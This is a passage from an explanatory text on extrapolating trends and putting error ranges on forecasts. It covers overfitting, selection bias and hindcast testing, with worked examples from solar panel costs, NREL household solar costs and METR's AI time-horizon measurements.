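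Record-only plots also hide a pause in progress. When no new model beats the record, the plot gains no points, and the last few still lie on a rising line. To check for both problems, a forecaster can plot every model tested to see whether typical models are also improving, and mark how long the current record has stood.

### More parameters and more attempts

Adding a parameter to a curve can't make its best in-sample fit worse, because the fitting program can always choose the value that restores the simpler curve. In practice the fit nearly always improves, because the new parameter lets the curve follow some of the noise. Overfitting happens when a curve matches the noise in past data so closely that its forecasts get worse.

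A fourth-degree polynomial has five parameters, so it can fit the logarithms of Moore's five counts exactly, with an R² of 1, even if it forecasts poorly.

| Year | Straight line | Polynomial | Chip in the 1967 photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 126 | 151 | 125 |
| 1967 | 252 | about 1,400 | about 264 |
| 1970 | about 2,000 | over $10^{15}$ | |

The polynomial is already more than five times too high after two years. For 1970, it predicts over a million billion components on one chip. An error that large is obvious, but a milder one might go unnoticed. A typical sign is that removing or slightly altering a single data point changes the forecast greatly, while the fit stays just as good.

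Scores such as AIC and BIC penalise a curve for its parameters, but they don't account for the other curves the forecaster tried and discarded. A forecaster who considers five curves, four starting years, three measures and two horizontal axes has 120 combinations to choose from, and the best of them will fit well partly by luck, even if it has only two parameters. Correcting R² for the number of variables does not solve the problem either. Granger and Newbold's averages of 0.26 to 0.59 in the table already include that correction, and all the relationships were false.

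Readers can't detect this from the finished graph, so they need to know how many curves, periods and measures the forecaster tried, and what dates the rejected ones gave. If most combinations that fit about equally well give similar dates, the choice hardly matters, but if the dates are decades apart, that spread is part of the uncertainty.

### Which trends become famous

The same selection happens across a field. Suppose a hundred people each publish a trend that has no real cause behind it, and each trend has a one in four chance of staying close to its line in each decade that follows. After ten years, about 25 will still look right. About six will after twenty years, and one or two after thirty. Textbooks will discuss those one or two, which will seem to have passed three decades of testing.

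Moore's 1975 paper is a small example of this. Its forecast of the number of components per chip became a standard example of successful extrapolation. Far fewer people remember its extrapolation of wafer sizes, which implied a 57-inch wafer.

The doomsday equation benefited from this kind of selection while its forecasts held. *Science* printed letters calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", but according to SciTechDaily, textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography regularly cited the equation from the 1960s to the 1980s, usually at face value. *Science* published a follow-up, *Is Doomsday on Target?*, in 1975, and Umpleby wrote another, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, in 1987. If population had fallen behind the curve in 1965, there would probably have been much less reason to publish follow-ups.

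The 1960 curve's thirty years of good forecasts were still better evidence than its original fit, because they came after the data that von Foerster and his colleagues had used. But they were weaker evidence than they seemed, since population changes slowly and several competing curves would also have stayed close to it for much of that time. Most of the difference between a hyperbola and a slower curve appears shortly before the hyperbola goes to infinity. The 1960 curve rises by 2.2 billion people between 1960 and 1990, and by more than 21 billion between 1990 and 2020.

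Forecasters who cite a famous trend as proof that extrapolation works have usually chosen it because they already know the outcome. To avoid this, they can choose the trends before looking at how they turned out, and count the failures as well as the successes. Nagy and colleagues came closer to doing this by testing 62 technologies together, but a collection like theirs can include only products whose costs and production were recorded for at least ten years, which leaves out many that failed early.

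## Putting an error range on an extended trend

The export price of a common type of Chinese solar panel rose by more than 30% between mid-December 2025 and 20 January 2026, to 11.5 cents per watt, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026). China was ending a rebate on exports, and the cells in the panels had become more expensive. A forecaster who had fitted a falling line to panel prices then had to decide whether the price would drop back to the line or resume its decline from the higher level. Ten months later the price was 10.6 cents, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026), so most of the rise had lasted.

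The two assumptions can go with almost the same line through the past, but they lead to very different error ranges. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write both as noisy versions of the generalised Moore's law. Let $y_t$ be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year $t$, and $\mu$ its average yearly change, which is negative when the cost falls. If shocks fade, then

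$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the shock in year $t$. It affects only that year's cost, and the next year starts again from the line. If shocks accumulate, the cost follows a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Applying this equation year after year from the start gives

$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_t$$

so the cost in any year includes every shock up to then. Suppose a shock raises this year's logarithm by 0.2, which makes the product 22% more expensive. If shocks fade, the forecast for ten years ahead hardly changes. If they accumulate, it rises by about 22%.

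Statistical tests can in principle distinguish the two cases, but most of the cost series Farmer and Lafond used were too short for the tests to work. They chose the random walk because it gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

### The formula

The random-walk forecast starts from the latest cost and adds the average past change for each year ahead. With $m$ past yearly changes, that average is

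$$\hat\mu = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

The costs in between cancel out, so the estimated slope depends only on the first and last values. The forecast for $\tau$ years ahead is $y_t + \hat\mu\tau$, and its error has two parts:

$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + n_{t+1} + \dots + n_{t+\tau}$$

The shocks in the sum are still to come. Let $K$ be the standard deviation of one year's shock, which Farmer and Lafond call the volatility. The variances of independent shocks add up, so $\tau$ of them have a variance of $K^2\tau$. The other part comes from the estimated slope. An average of $m$ changes has a variance of $K^2/m$, and the forecast multiplies any error in the slope by $\tau$, so its variance is $K^2\tau^2/m$. Together,

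$$E[\mathcal{E}^2] = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The uncertain slope and the future shocks contribute equally to the forecast error when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that point, the slope contributes more.

With twenty past changes, a volatility of 0.15 and a forecast ten years ahead, the bracket is 10 + 100/20, or 15. The standard error is 0.15 × √15, or 0.58, and $e^{0.58}$ is about 1.8, so the cost could easily be the forecast multiplied or divided by 1.8. More history would help only a little, because even with a perfectly known slope, future shocks would still leave a factor of 1.6.

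The forecaster also has to estimate $K$ from the same twenty changes. Farmer and Lafond account for this by multiplying the expected squared error by $(m-1)/(m-3)$ and replacing the normal distribution with Student's t, which makes large errors more probable. For a product that costs \$100 today and whose logarithm falls by 0.10 a year, the central forecast after ten years is \$37, and the 95% range is \$11 to \$124, which includes the possibility that the price doesn't fall.

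A plain regression would print a much narrower band. It assumes that shocks fade, and its standard error for a new observation at date $x$ is

$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of data points and $s$ is the typical size of the residuals. A random walk with a volatility of 0.15 typically gives an $s$ of about 0.19 when a forecaster fits a line to 21 yearly costs. The table shows both standard errors, with the factor either way in brackets.

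| Years ahead | Regression | Random-walk formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 (1.23) | 0.15 (1.17) |
| 5 | 0.21 (1.24) | 0.38 (1.45) |
| 10 | 0.23 (1.26) | 0.58 (1.79) |
| 20 | 0.28 (1.32) | 0.95 (2.58) |

The regression band is wider for the first year, because the regression doesn't account for how far the latest cost is from the line. After that it barely widens. If shocks accumulate, the regression's forecast for ten years ahead will typically miss by about 0.66, nearly three times the stated error of 0.23. Some plotting programs shade only the uncertainty of the line itself, which is 0.14 here.

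### 53 technologies on one curve

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, including transistors, DNA sequencing and milk. For each one, they pretended to be in a past year, estimated the slope and volatility from the five changes up to then, and forecast every later year in the data, up to twenty years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts with known outcomes.

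An error of 0.3 is enormous for milk, whose yearly volatility is 0.02, but ordinary for transistors, whose volatility is 0.24. To compare errors across technologies and forecast lengths, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the estimated volatility and by the square root of $\tau + \tau^2/m$. If the formula is right, the scaled errors should all follow the same Student distribution.

The errors grew with the horizon in roughly the predicted way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is that shocks are not independent. A year in which costs fall unusually fast tends to precede another one. Yearly averages alone can produce this pattern, since a sudden price change in the middle of a year lowers or raises two yearly averages in succession. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock repeat the following year:

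$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

Here $v_t$ is the new shock and $\theta$ is the share of it that returns a year later. For long histories and long forecasts, Lafond and colleagues give a convenient approximation, which multiplies the squared error by

$$\frac{(1+\theta)^2}{1+\theta^2}$$

Most of the series were too short for a separate estimate of $\theta$, so Farmer and Lafond used one value for all. With $\theta$ set to 0.63, the predicted size of the errors matched the actual size at nearly every horizon, and the rescaled errors fitted the Student distribution about as well as simulated data did. This value makes the error range about 38% wider, which raises the factor of 1.8 in the worked example to 2.2.

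This agreement is partly due to their choosing 0.63 to match the same errors. Averaging the values estimated for individual technologies gives only 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low. Still, a single value made the formula work across twenty horizons and dozens of products, and it was possible that no value would.

The 6,391 forecasts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because they overlap in time and a long series yields far more of them than a short one. American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for about a fifth of them. Farmer and Lafond found similar results when they gave each technology equal weight, and they handled the overlap by running the same test on thousands of artificial data sets.

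Their selection of technologies is harder to correct for. They kept only technologies whose costs had fallen significantly over the complete series, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. This excluded nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and several products whose costs did not fall significantly. A forecaster at the time could not have known to exclude them. Even within the selected group, progress was slightly slower than predicted at the longest horizons, although the bias was not statistically significant at horizons of up to eleven years.

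In the test, forecasts for these technologies were also better when they used more old data. As the number of past changes used in each estimate rose from four to sixteen, errors shrank about as much as they would have if the slopes had stayed constant.

### The solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, which cost \$0.82 per watt in 2013. Using 33 past changes, they estimated a slope of −0.10 a year and a volatility of 0.15. They concluded that prices would very probably keep falling, but that there was roughly a 5% chance that a module would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, after inflation.

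That 5% depends heavily on $\theta$. In a later solar forecast, Lafond and colleagues used 0.23, which they got by averaging the estimates from individual technologies. The table shows the original forecast under three values of $\theta$, with everything else unchanged.

| $\theta$ | Standard error for 2030 | Chance of no fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 1.3% |
| 0.23 | 0.90 | 3% |
| 0.63 | 1.03 | 5% |

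Prices have since fallen faster than the central forecast. The median forecast for 2026 was about 22 cents in 2013 dollars, with a standard error of 0.86. The Chinese export price of 10.6 cents in November 2026 is 0.9 standard errors below that median. Adjusting for inflation widens the gap, but even if the dollar had lost a third of its value since 2013, the gap would be only 1.3 standard errors.

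The outcome fell within the forecast's 95% range for 2026, but this was an easy test because the range runs from 4 cents to \$1.21, a factor of about thirty. A range calculated without any correction for repeated shocks would also have contained the outcome. The 5% scenario would require the export price to rise almost eightfold by 2030, even before inflation.

The answer also depends on the buyer's location. S&P Global put the price of similar modules delivered to the United States, with duties paid, at about 33 cents in December 2025, after new tariffs. Adjusted for inflation, that is close to the median forecast for 2025 of 25 cents in 2013 dollars, while the international price was well below it. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* gives a price of about 9 cents at the end of 2025 and attributes the steep falls of 2023 and 2024 to overcapacity and intense competition. Some of that decline may therefore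 reflect lower profits as well as lower production costs.

### Errors outside the formula

The formula assumes that the average yearly change stays constant. If costs are approaching a floor, perhaps set by the price of raw materials, the forecast range will be centred too low. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) report in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* that solar power costs have begun to stabilise, and they expect slower declines until 2035. A random-walk forecast treats the start of such a slowdown as random shocks and adjusts its predicted rate of decline only slightly each year.

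A change in how the data are measured causes a different problem. The long price series in Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources, and from 2010 it uses prices for modules sold in Europe. If the European price differs from the earlier measure, the join looks like a price shock that never happened. Similarly, when METR moved to a set of 228 tasks, the measured time horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. The formula cannot account for such a change in advance, and if a forecaster replaces the whole series at once, the change will not appear in the past volatility either.

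Farmer and Lafond point out that their data contain several breaks in trend, so the observed errors already reflect breaks of that size. They also found little sign that extreme errors were more common than the Student distribution implies. But many of their series describe chemicals and come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis and can't show how a sudden jump in the price of oil would affect the cost of making plastics. A war, an export ban or a collapse in investment can likewise be a larger shock than any in the data used to estimate $K$.

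### Short AI series

AI series have few points, and developers release models at irregular intervals. The formula can handle the uneven gaps if the variance of a shock grows in proportion to the time between measurements. The squared error then becomes

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{S}\right)$$

where $S$ is the number of years that the data cover. The number of points no longer appears, because the slope still depends only on the first and last values. Testing twice as many models in the same period would improve the estimate of $K$ but would leave the slope as uncertain as before.

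Six systems that METR tested on its 228 tasks span 2.7 years, from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes. The natural logarithm of the horizon rose by 1.67 a year, so the horizon doubled every 151 days. Averaging the squared surprises, each divided by the length of its gap, gives a $K$ of about 0.95. The forecast for November 2026 is 28 hours, with a standard error of 1.12 in the logarithm, or a factor of three either way.

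That means a range of 9 to 87 hours, with about a one-in-three chance that the actual figure falls outside it. A 95% range, calculated with Student's t because there are so few changes, would run from just over one hour to more than 600. The lower limit makes no sense because Opus 4.5 had already reached 5 hours, and a record cannot fall unless METR revises the measurement. A dozen points would help, but the true volatility could still easily be 30% lower or 75% higher than the estimate.

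Measurement error accounts for an unknown part of that volatility. OpenAI's o3 came out 51 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its measured horizon was twice as long. The trend alone predicts a rise of about 26%, so the measured rise exceeded the trend by 0.47 in natural logarithms. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5 implies a measurement error of about 0.37. If two systems have independent errors of that size, the difference between them has an error of 0.52, which is enough to explain the whole excess. The formula nevertheless treats the excess as real progress and scales it up to a high annual volatility.

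Measurement errors are temporary shocks. If the tasks happen to suit o3, its measured horizon will be too long, but the error does not carry over to the next system. One reading that is too high produces a large rise followed by a small one, so successive changes are negatively correlated, the reverse of what Farmer and Lafond found in their cost data. Using their $\theta$ of 0.63 would widen a range that is already too wide.

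Measurement error can make the estimated volatility much too high. Suppose the true volatility is 0.3, METR measures a new system every three months, and each measurement has an independent error of 0.37. Real shocks then contribute 0.02 to the variance of each change and measurement error contributes 0.27, so the formula would give a volatility of 1.1. In practice the errors are partly shared, because METR gives every system the same tasks, and the shared part cancels when one horizon is compared with the next.

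Measurement may not account for all of the 0.95, however. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. At the speed of METR's series, their straight-line fit to that relationship gives a volatility of 1.3, and their curved fit gives 0.7. Neither is reliable here, since both fits describe costs, and DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data, improved only half as fast as METR's series.

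Some statistical models estimate real shocks and measurement errors together and start the forecast somewhere between the latest point and the trend line. With a dozen points, such a model can barely separate the shocks from the errors. Pooling many series helped with Farmer and Lafond's short ones, but it helps less in AI because different benchmarks mostly test the same systems, so one unusually good model raises the scores on all of them.

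A forecaster can at least show how much the split between real volatility and measurement error matters. If the true volatility is 0.3 and the rest is independent measurement error, the range for November 2026 narrows from 9–87 hours to 15–53. Four years ahead, the standard error is a factor of about 4 with the lower volatility and about 20 with the higher. At that distance, most of the variance from real shocks comes from uncertainty in the slope, because the forecast covers a longer period than the 2.7 years of data behind it.

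## Testing the curve on data it has not seen

An error range is only useful if the curve at its centre has roughly the right shape, and a close fit to past data is weak evidence that it does. A forecaster can get better evidence, without waiting years for an outcome, by hiding the most recent data, forecasting them from the rest and comparing the forecast with the hidden data. A bad curve can come close once by chance, so forecasters usually repeat this test, called a hindcast, from many past dates.

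Before making any forecasts, the forecaster writes down the candidate curves, how far ahead to forecast and how to score the results. For a quantity that grows or shrinks exponentially, a sensible score is the logarithmic error, ln(actual/forecast), because forecasts of twice the actual value and half the actual value then have errors of the same size. The forecaster next picks a cut-off date, fits every candidate to the data up to that date, forecasts the later values and records the errors. The forecaster then moves the cut-off forward by one observation and repeats the fits and forecasts, until the data run out. Each fit can use all the data up to the cut-off (an expanding window) or only the latest few years of it (a rolling window).

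The candidates should include a simple benchmark, such as a forecast that nothing will change. If a curve forecasts no better than that benchmark a given number of years ahead, it is no use for forecasting that far ahead, however well it fits the earlier data.

### A worked example

*Documenting 15 Years of Reductions in U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System Costs* (2025), by Ramasamy, Zuboy and colleagues at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), gives yearly figures for the levelised cost of electricity from American household solar systems. Levelised cost is roughly the lifetime cost of a system, including financing, divided by the electricity it produces. In 2024 dollars, it fell from 61.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 14.6 cents in 2024.

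Suppose a forecaster wants to predict this cost three years ahead and compares three methods. The first fits a least-squares line to the logarithms of all the costs so far and extends it. The second starts from the latest cost and applies the average past change, as in a random walk with drift. The third assumes the cost will stay the same.

The first round uses the costs for 2010 to 2014, which were 61.5, 51.7, 35.6, 29.8 and 25.0 cents. The fitted line falls by 21% a year and fits well, with an R² of 0.98. It forecasts 11.9 cents for 2017. The actual cost was 19.1 cents, so the error is ln(19.1/11.9), or 0.47. The no-change forecast of 25.0 cents has an error of −0.27. The table shows this round and the seven that follow, with costs in cents.

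| Data up to | Forecast for | Straight line | Latest cost plus average change | No change | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2017 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 25.0 | 19.1 |
| 2015 | 2018 | 10.9 | 12.0 | 22.2 | 17.7 |
| 2016 | 2019 | 10.3 | 11.7 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 19.1 | 15.5 |
| 2018 | 2021 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 17.7 | 14.2 |
| 2019 | 2022 | 9.2 | 10.6 | 16.4 | 14.7 |
| 2020 | 2023 | 8.9 | 10.3 | 15.5 | 13.2 |
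| 2021 | 2024 | 8.4 | 9.5 | 14.2 | 14.6 |

To combine the rounds, the forecaster squares each method's eight errors, averages the squares and takes the square root. The result is 0.46 for the straight line, which means it typically misses by a factor of 1.59. The average change scores 0.34 (a factor of 1.41) and no change scores 0.19 (a factor of 1.21).

The no-change forecast was the most accurate in every round, even though the cost fell by more than 40% between 2014 and 2024. It was usually too high, but the other two forecasts were too low by a larger margin. Costs had dropped steeply before 2014, and because the window expands, those early years stayed in every later fit and kept the slope too steep. Without the no-change benchmark, the forecaster would have concluded that the average-change method was the best.

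### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their 62 technologies. For each technology and each past year, they fitted six formulas to all the earlier data and forecast the unit cost in every later year. Three of the formulas were Moore's law, Wright's law and a version of Wright's law with production lagged by a year. In Goddard's law, costs fall because of economies of scale, so it uses annual production instead of cumulative production. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's formula uses both, and Nordhaus's combines cumulative production with time.

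Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's formula because its forecasts were erratic, even though it fit the data well. The earlier example shows how this can happen. If a product's cost falls 10% a year while its cumulative production grows 30% a year, one version of the formula attributes the whole fall to time. Another version has costs rising by about 30% a year with time, with growing production more than offsetting the increase. Both match the past perfectly, and in real data a little noise determines which one the fitting program picks. If growth in cumulative production then slows to 10% a year, the first version still predicts a 10% yearly fall in cost, while the second predicts a rise of about 14% a year.

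That left five formulas and 37,745 forecast errors. Long-range errors are larger and more scattered than short-range ones, so Nagy and colleagues looked for a transformation that would make them easier to compare. They found that the square root of the absolute logarithmic error rose roughly in a straight line with the number of years ahead, $\tau$:

$$\sqrt{\left|\log y - \log \hat{y}\right|} \approx a + b\tau$$

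Here $y$ is the actual cost and $\hat{y}$ the forecast. The starting error $a$ was between 0.16 and 0.19 for all five formulas, and the yearly growth $b$ was between 0.024 and 0.028. The logarithms appear to be base 10, since the paper equates an error of 0.5 with a factor of three. With $a$ at 0.175 and $b$ at 0.025, a forecast ten years ahead has a root error of 0.425. Squaring that gives an error of 0.18, or a factor of about 1.5.

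| Years ahead | Typical miss |
|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.1 |
| 5 | factor of 1.2 |
| 10 | factor of 1.5 |
| 20 | factor of 2.9 |

Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The errors of Moore's law grew slightly faster as forecasts reached further ahead, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Goddard's law was significantly worse than the others at short range, which suggests that cumulative production contains information that yearly production lacks. The errors of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's formula grew significantly faster than those of Wright's law, which Nagy and colleagues attribute to overfitting caused by the formula's extra parameter.

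The differences between formulas are small compared with those between technologies. With the starting error held at 0.17, the values of $b$ for the five formulas give a typical ten-year miss of about 1.5 to 1.6, while the values for different technologies give one of about 1.2 to 2.2. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Someone forecasting a product's cost will therefore learn more from how erratic that cost has been than from choosing between Moore's and Wright's laws.

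Wright's narrow lead may disappear in real forecasting, because forecasters also have to guess future production. The comparison also lacked a no-change benchmark. If a product's cost halves in ten years, assuming no change misses by a factor of two, so a curve that typically misses by a factor of 1.5 does better. But if the cost falls by only 2% a year, assuming no change misses by a factor of about 1.2 over the same period, and the curve does worse.

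Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws using a rolling window of six years, and Wright's law again did only slightly better. According to their review, Alberth found in 2008 that Wright's law was far better, but he measured forecast horizons in doublings of production instead of years.

They also plotted each Moore's law error against the Wright's law error for the same forecast. In the vast majority of cases, the two errors had the same sign and a similar size, which Sahal's result explains. A forecaster who gets the same date from both laws therefore learns little more than from one alone. Averaging the two forecasts hardly helps either. If their errors are equal in size and have a correlation of 0.95, the average has an error only about 1% smaller, compared with 29% smaller if the errors were independent.

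### The 2020 solar forecast

Nagy and colleagues ended by forecasting the future cost of household solar electricity. They fitted Moore's law to costs from 1977 to 2009 and predicted 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. The range covers only a typical miss and is narrower than a 95% range, so a result outside it would not have been surprising. Costs had risen just before 2009, but the forecast started from the trend line instead of the latest cost, in effect assuming that the rise would fade.

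The forecast and the actual cost can be compared only in the same year's dollars. The forecast is probably in 2005 dollars. Our World in Data's *Cost of generating electricity (new capacity) using photovoltaic cells in the US* (2026) gives that unit for a series it credits to Nagy and colleagues and an earlier author. American consumer prices rose by about 60% between 2005 and 2024, so the central forecast of 6 cents becomes 9.6 cents in 2024 dollars, and the range becomes about 5 to 19 cents. Ramasamy and colleagues put the actual cost of household solar electricity in 2020 at 15.5 cents, without the federal tax credit. That is within the range but 1.6 times the central forecast.

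The ratio is approximate, because a levelised cost depends on assumptions about interest rates, sunshine and the life of the system, which may differ between the two sources. Comparing the forecast with the wrong type of solar installation would cause a much bigger error. Electricity from large solar plants cost 5.5 cents in 2020, which would make solar power look more than 40% cheaper than predicted. Nagy and colleagues had noted that industrial-scale solar electricity typically cost about two-thirds as much as household solar, but by 2020 it cost closer to one-third as much.

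The costs of household systems explain most of the shortfall. Between 2010 and 2020, the cost of the panels in a household system fell 85%, from \$3.28 to \$0.50 per watt. "Soft" costs, such as permits, overheads and finding customers, fell only 43%, from \$3.22 to \$1.83, and by 2020 they made up more than half the total. A single exponential trend fits the total well while its largest part is falling fast, but as that part shrinks, the total falls more slowly because the slower-falling parts make up more of it.

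A no-change forecast would have done much worse than Moore's law this time, because NREL's figure for the end of 2009 was 61.5 cents, four times the cost in 2020. From 2014 onwards, however, no change was more accurate than the fitted line in every three-year test. The ranking of methods depends on the starting date even for a single technology, so a forecaster should not rely on one famous success or failure.

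The official assessment of progress toward the 2020 target also changed. In February 2021, NREL's *Documenting a Decade of Cost Declines for PV Systems* put household systems 93% of the way to the government's target of 10 cents for 2020. The 2025 report, which adjusted the target for inflation and used some revised cost figures, shows them meeting it on time. For a clear test, a forecaster should specify which source and edition of the data will be used to judge the forecast.

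### Eight curves for AI progress

In April 2026, Epoch AI used an expanding-window test to check whether AI progress had sped up. It tested four measures: its own Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and performance on WeirdML. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which an AI system gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

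The simplest of the eight candidates, a straight line, was the benchmark. Another had one line for reasoning models and another for all other models. A third was either a straight line or a line with one change of slope, whichever had the better BIC. The other five were smooth curves that could steepen over time, ranging from one that accelerates very slowly to a hyperbola.

Epoch AI set the first cut-off between January 2024 and January 2025, depending on the measure, so that each curve had at least four or five points to fit. It then moved the cut-off forward one observation at a time and calculated the errors for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. Before looking at the results, it chose six months as the main test because that was long enough to test forecasting without using up too much of the short history.

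Companies release models at uneven intervals, so a busy month could count too heavily or look like faster progress. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that set a record, another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other two turned the records into daily values. For the first two, it scored errors both by release and by day, giving six versions of the test for each measure and 24 in total. Using five horizons would have produced 120 rankings to choose from, so it was important to pick one horizon in advance.

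| Measure | First cut-off | Best curve at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | June 2024 | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| Combined mathematics score | September 2024 | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| WeirdML score | January 2025 | Single straight line |

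On the first three measures, reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The main conclusions held in all four versions of the data.

Epoch AI also checked whether each curve's win depended on particular observations. It reran the comparison leaving out each observation in turn or, for the daily data, each tenth of the data. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns among the best performers. For each of the three measures that showed acceleration, several steepening curves also did well. The test therefore favours acceleration over a single straight line, but it does not show which accelerating curve is right or how fast progress will be.

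The three results also overlap, because all three measures mainly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much. The WeirdML result could be an example, since few developers train models for such restrictive conditions. But the WeirdML data cover only about one year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change.

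The test did not focus on slowdowns. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the study can't show whether an S-shaped curve would have forecast better. Epoch AI also constrained the five smooth curves so that they could not bend downwards.

### Fewer independent tests than forecasts

Moving the cut-off forward produces many forecasts from a short series, but neighbouring forecasts share most of their data and are tested against many of the same outcomes. The solar example has eight rounds, but the decade from 2014 to 2024 contains only three non-overlapping three-year periods. The straight line was too low all eight times because of the same slowdown, so the eight errors are much closer to one piece of evidence than to eight.

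Lafond and colleagues measured the effect with simulated data. They first ran overlapping hindcasts on 200 cost series of 50 years each. Then they generated 198,000 seven-year series and took one forecast from each, which gave the same number of errors without any overlap. They knew the true volatility in both cases. Only the errors from the separate forecasts matched the theoretical distribution, so they judged their results on real data against simulated data sets, as Farmer and Lafond had done.

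Epoch AI's study has even fewer separate periods. Between the first cut-off and publication in April 2026, METR's time horizons allow four non-overlapping six-month periods, the Capabilities Index and the mathematics score allow three each, and WeirdML allows two. The periods for different measures mostly contain the same models and the same change in training methods. Removing one observation at a time shows whether a single model determined the ranking, but not what the ranking would have been if reasoning models had arrived two years later.

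A six-month test is also weak evidence about the next five years. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 131 days on one curve, while on another the first doubling takes 131 days and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Time ahead | How far the second curve is above the first |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 2% |
| 1 year | 24% |
| 2 years | 4.5 times |
| 3.6 years | infinitely far |

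METR's measurements can be off by a factor of two, so a six-month test could not tell these curves apart, and even a one-year test could do so only with luck. A forecaster who wants to compare them for a five-year forecast needs hindcasts over about five years, and METR's series is long enough for only one or two. Until more data are available, forecasters have to choose between such curves mainly on the basis of arguments about what drives progress.

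### What the forecaster already knows

The fitting program in a hindcast uses only the earlier data, but the person who chose the candidate methods has usually seen the later data too. In the solar example, a forecaster who notices that the steep early years made the straight line's forecasts worse might add a fourth method, which repeats the change of the latest three years. Its typical miss is a factor of 1.24, almost as good as the 1.21 for assuming no change. If the forecaster also starts the test in 2015 instead of 2014, the new method does better, with a typical miss of 1.17 against 1.20 for no change. Each forecast still uses only data from before its cut-off, but the forecaster used the full table to come up with the new method and to decide to drop the first round.

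Epoch AI's winning curve has the same weakness. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, after the first cut-offs for the Capabilities Index and the time horizon, so there were none to fit a line to at those dates. Hardly any forecaster in June 2024 would have proposed the split. Epoch AI also chose its candidate curves after finding a change of slope in its index. The split can predict a future model's score only if someone specifies which type of model it will be. The study is good evidence that the split describes what happened, but weaker evidence that a forecaster using the same method would have seen the acceleration coming, or would see the next one.

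Later knowledge can also enter the test through revised data. Ramasamy and colleagues note that later NREL reports sometimes adjusted earlier figures to show trends more clearly, so a forecaster in 2014 would not have had exactly the numbers used in the solar test. NREL also changed its financing assumptions in 2020 and calculated the 2021 and 2022 household costs over 25 years instead of 30, which accounts for part of the apparent slowdown. METR's switch to a larger set of tasks similarly changed its earlier figures. A strict hindcast needs the data as published at each cut-off.

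Publishing a forecast before the outcome avoids all of these problems, and some AI forecasts are now old enough to score. John Crox reviewed Cotra's and Davidson's in 2025. Another small test uses the doubling times that Kwa and colleagues published in 2025, which were 207 days for the whole period since 2019 and 143 days for systems released in 2024. OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025 with a horizon of 94 minutes on METR's original tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed 222 days later. Over that interval, the slower rate gives a horizon of 198 minutes and the faster rate gives 276. METR measured 289 minutes on the same tasks.

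The faster rate was closer, which fits Epoch AI's finding of an acceleration. But this is only one roughly measured outcome, and it tests a forecast just seven months ahead. The forecasts people most want to check are for the late 2020s and early 2030s.

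## Exponential growth or levelling off: a test case from AI

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania disputed METR's claim that time horizons are growing exponentially. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's measurements and found that growth had already passed its steepest point. METR has since tested several newer AI systems, and the results provide a check on both curves.

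### METR's exponential trend

Kwa and colleagues claimed in 2025 that the 50% time horizon had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. A straight line fitted to 11 leading systems on a logarithmic axis had an R² of at least 0.96, with the exact value depending on the data and method. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) gives METR's R² as 0.98.

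METR also fitted a straight line in ordinary hours and a hyperbola, and both fitted poorly. METR measured a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, from February 2019, and 94 minutes for o3, from April 2025. A straight line between these two points gives 47 minutes for March 2022, halfway between them, but GPT-3.5, from that month, had a horizon of only about 30 seconds. An exponential through the same points gives just under two minutes, which is too long by a factor of three or four, compared with about ninety for the straight line.

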